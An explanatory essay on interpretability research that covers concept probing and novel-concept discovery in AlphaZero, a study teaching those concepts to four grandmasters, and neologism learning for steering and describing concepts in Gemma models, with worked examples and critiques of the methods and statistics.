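In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained probes to find when and where human chess concepts appear in the network. According to The Decoder, the concepts included king safety and material advantage (having the more valuable pieces), and the positions came from about 100,000 human games. AlphaZero first learned the values of the pieces, then learned a lot of basic opening knowledge in a short time.

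The final version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, concludes that probes could accurately detect many human concepts in the network, even though AlphaZero was never trained on human games or rewarded for playing like a human. So chess players' vocabulary describes some of what the network represents. But a probe needs human labels, and AlphaZero plays better than the people who supply them.

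### Finding a concept without a label

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that players don't have. They started from AlphaZero's choices instead of from human labels. When AlphaZero chooses one line and rejects another, they assume that some concept explains the choice and that a direction in the network's representation corresponds to it. They look for a vector *v* that solves this problem:

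$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

*z*⁺ represents a position on the chosen line, *z*⁻ represents a position on a rejected line, *t* counts the moves, and *j* marks the move at which the rejected line branches off. Each position's score is *v* · *z*, calculated by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Every position on the chosen line must score at least as high as its counterpart on each rejected line. Of the vectors that meet this condition, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

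Suppose the representation has only two numbers:

| Move | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, −2) |

The first number is higher on the chosen line both times, while the second is higher once and lower once. The solution is *v* = (1, 0), which scores the chosen line 3 and 4 and the rejected line 2 and 3. (This example requires a margin of 1. Without a margin, a vector of zeros would satisfy the published inequality, so the working version presumably has one too.)

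When the point of a line is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

An earlier preprint, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), checks the method on concepts that players already have names for. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for strategic themes, but only 76% for the measures built into Stockfish, another chess program. When the researchers pushed the representation in the direction of a strategic theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is good evidence for the method, but not for any particular new concept, because the researchers tested only named themes.

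### Keeping what is teachable and new

The layer has 16,384 numbers, and one position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities, so a vector could satisfy them all by luck. A vector could also describe a plan that works in only one position. Other vectors will correspond to concepts that players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore filter the candidates.

They first restrict the search to positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in its training prefer different moves. Whatever explains the difference must be something AlphaZero learned late in training.

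The next filter tests whether a second network can learn the concept from examples. The examples, called prototypes, are other positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. It trains on some of them by minimising this loss:

$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(x),\, \pi_{\text{student}}(x)\big]$$

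Each π is a network's list of probabilities for the moves in position *x*, and KL measures how far the student's list is from the teacher's. If the teacher gives two moves 80% and 20% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the KL is 0.83. Once the student reaches 70% and 30%, the KL falls to 0.03.

The researchers then count how often the student picks the teacher's move in prototypes it hasn't seen. As a control, they train another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they show, prototypes taught the concept much faster than random positions did. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

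The last filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They reduced each set to a list of basic directions, *a* for AlphaZero and *h* for humans, and measured how well *k* directions from each list could rebuild the concept's vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

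Suppose the concept is (0.6, 0.8), human games supply only the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The human direction can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's directions leave no error, so the novelty is the difference, 0.64. A concept passes if its novelty is positive for every *k* tried.

The novelty test removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and about 17 would pass both. The novelty test is the weaker of the two because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably makes them easier to rebuild from those games than from human games. A concept could also be rare in human games because players know it but consider it too risky.

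### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to people. In the preprint, they thank the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each participant received three or four concepts and attempted four puzzles per concept before learning and about four new ones afterwards. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

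In the first phase, the players spent two hours choosing moves for a set of puzzles and writing down their reasoning. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they had two hours for new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's reasoning wasn't wrong.

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
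|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last two changes as 16 and 6. A change of 6 would fit 7 correct out of 16.)

In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to attack a knight and provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, whereas without the advance that sacrifice loses. The player called the provocation "clever". In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king, which the player called "not natural". The player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before learning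 and two afterwards.

Another concept involved playing for space while a pawn down. The player who studied it had found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle beforehand, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player probably didn't learn the concept.

### Did they learn the concepts?

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before learning the concepts and 24 of 51 afterwards. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and results that uneven imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, a gain of 0.85 would be unlikely to come from luck.

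It is harder to tell what caused the gain, because the study had no control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, players might score higher just by looking harder for strange, slow moves, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players are less open to such priming because they already search for unobvious ideas. Their argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

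The experiment with networks included the necessary control, a student trained on random positions, but the study with grandmasters had no equivalent. It would have needed other grandmasters to spend the hour on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, then solve the same final puzzles. Without this control, the results are better evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's examples than that they learned 13 separate concepts. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

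The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is not always the same as good practical play. In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a move that forces a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also draw but give the opponent a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero was trained to play an equally strong opponent, so its training did not favor moves that invite mistakes. The researchers also didn't require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the alternatives, because that would have removed interesting strategic puzzles. Some answers scored as wrong may therefore have been good moves.

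### What an expert can check without a definition

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful with the irrelevant parts removed. For each new concept, they rely on a vector, a set of examples and success in play instead of a written definition. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify.

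A grandmaster can still check whether a plan works by playing through each example, trying other replies and using another program. This is a stronger check than most doctors have on a model's prediction, because a chess line can be tested in minutes. She can also apply what she learned to her own games.

She cannot easily check whether the examples share a single idea. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles described above have in common. She also cannot tell for certain whether a new position is an example of the concept. She could use the vector to check, but only with AlphaZero's network, which DeepMind has not released.

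To test whether a grandmaster has learned a concept, researchers could mix new examples of it with equally difficult positions from other concepts and ask her to sort them. If she sorted them well, she would have learned to recognise the concept even if she couldn't put it into words. If she solved the puzzles but couldn't sort them, she might have learned something more general about AlphaZero's style.

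The researchers tried to relate the new concepts to named ones. They predicted each concept's strength in a position from the strengths of the others, and linked two concepts when their relationship was statistically significant. The concept behind the bishop puzzle had strong links to "space" and "recapture". These links hint at its meaning, but a link to a named concept is not very informative because the full graph contains 29% of all possible links.

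### Coining new words

Researchers can also invent a term when none exists. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so researchers need new words for the models' concepts. Kim also worked on the chess study.

They argue that a familiar label makes researchers more likely to see what they expect. When OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, people called it the "sentiment neuron". A name such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind them that the model's concept may differ from the human one. They prefer short names to long descriptions because people can easily combine short words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

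Their method adds a word *w* to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, *E_w*:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Each example in the dataset *D* has a prompt *x* containing the new word, a preferred response *y_c* and a rejected response *y_r*. The loss 𝓛 falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model handles prompts without the word exactly as before.

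They tried three words on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google:

- The first word asked for a response of a certain length. Ordinary Gemma never met the length limits in the test, while many responses did with the new word.
- The second asked for variety. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and nearly always said 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, its chance of having hit a randomly chosen target was only about 20%. The new word raised this substantially.
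- The third, "good_M", stood for Gemma's own idea of a good response. Gemma rated several of its responses to each prompt, and the word learned from the best and worst. Asking for "extremely good_M" responses gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M".

Only the third experiment resembles the chess study, because the first two teach the model something people already understand. The third experiment's result is modest and also suggests a problem with new words.

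### Can a new word hide a muddle?

A new word may name several unrelated things, or something that changes whenever researchers retrain the model. In one example, the "extremely good_M" response was effusive, while the "extremely not good_M" one was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe. Effusiveness and refusal are not opposites, so "good_M" may combine at least two concepts, and the shared name makes this easy to miss.

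The paper by Hewitt and colleagues suggests a reply to this objection, though it doesn't address it directly. They concede that new words don't guarantee a faithful account of a model's concepts, and they judge a word by whether it communicates something useful. If "good_M" responses were good but too long, a user could ask for "good_M but short" and see whether that worked. This standard is reasonable for a tool but less satisfactory for a specialist, since a word that mixes two concepts can work well until a case comes up where only one of them applies.

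A later paper tests new words more thoroughly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts on a newer Gemma model, then asked the model to describe each word. To test a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how far the responses moved from Gemma's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

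$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{usual score}}{\text{training score} - \text{usual score}}$$

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the words and many of the descriptions worked well on new questions. But the word for frequent use of "like" worked far better than the model's description of it, so a model can respond correctly to a word without being able to define it.

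A description can also produce the intended behavior without being accurate. One description of the word for incorrect answers mentioned truncated sentences and missing words. Gemma also generated "lack" as a synonym for the word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap, and also shortened responses from Gemini, a different Google model. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". A person who read "lack" as a definition would misunderstand the concept, even though the word passes an intervention test.

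The researchers also trained words for five more complex concepts, such as language related to islands, and four of the words worked about as well as the full written instruction or better. They could often combine separate words in one prompt. This is some evidence against the worry about muddled concepts, but the researchers had chosen these concepts themselves and knew what each word should mean.

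Before naming an unfamiliar concept, researchers would have to find out whether it is a single concept. They could train the word several times on different examples, check that each version has the same effect, and then look for prompts where the effects differ. For chess, they could repeat Schut and colleagues' search on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and check whether the same positions group together.
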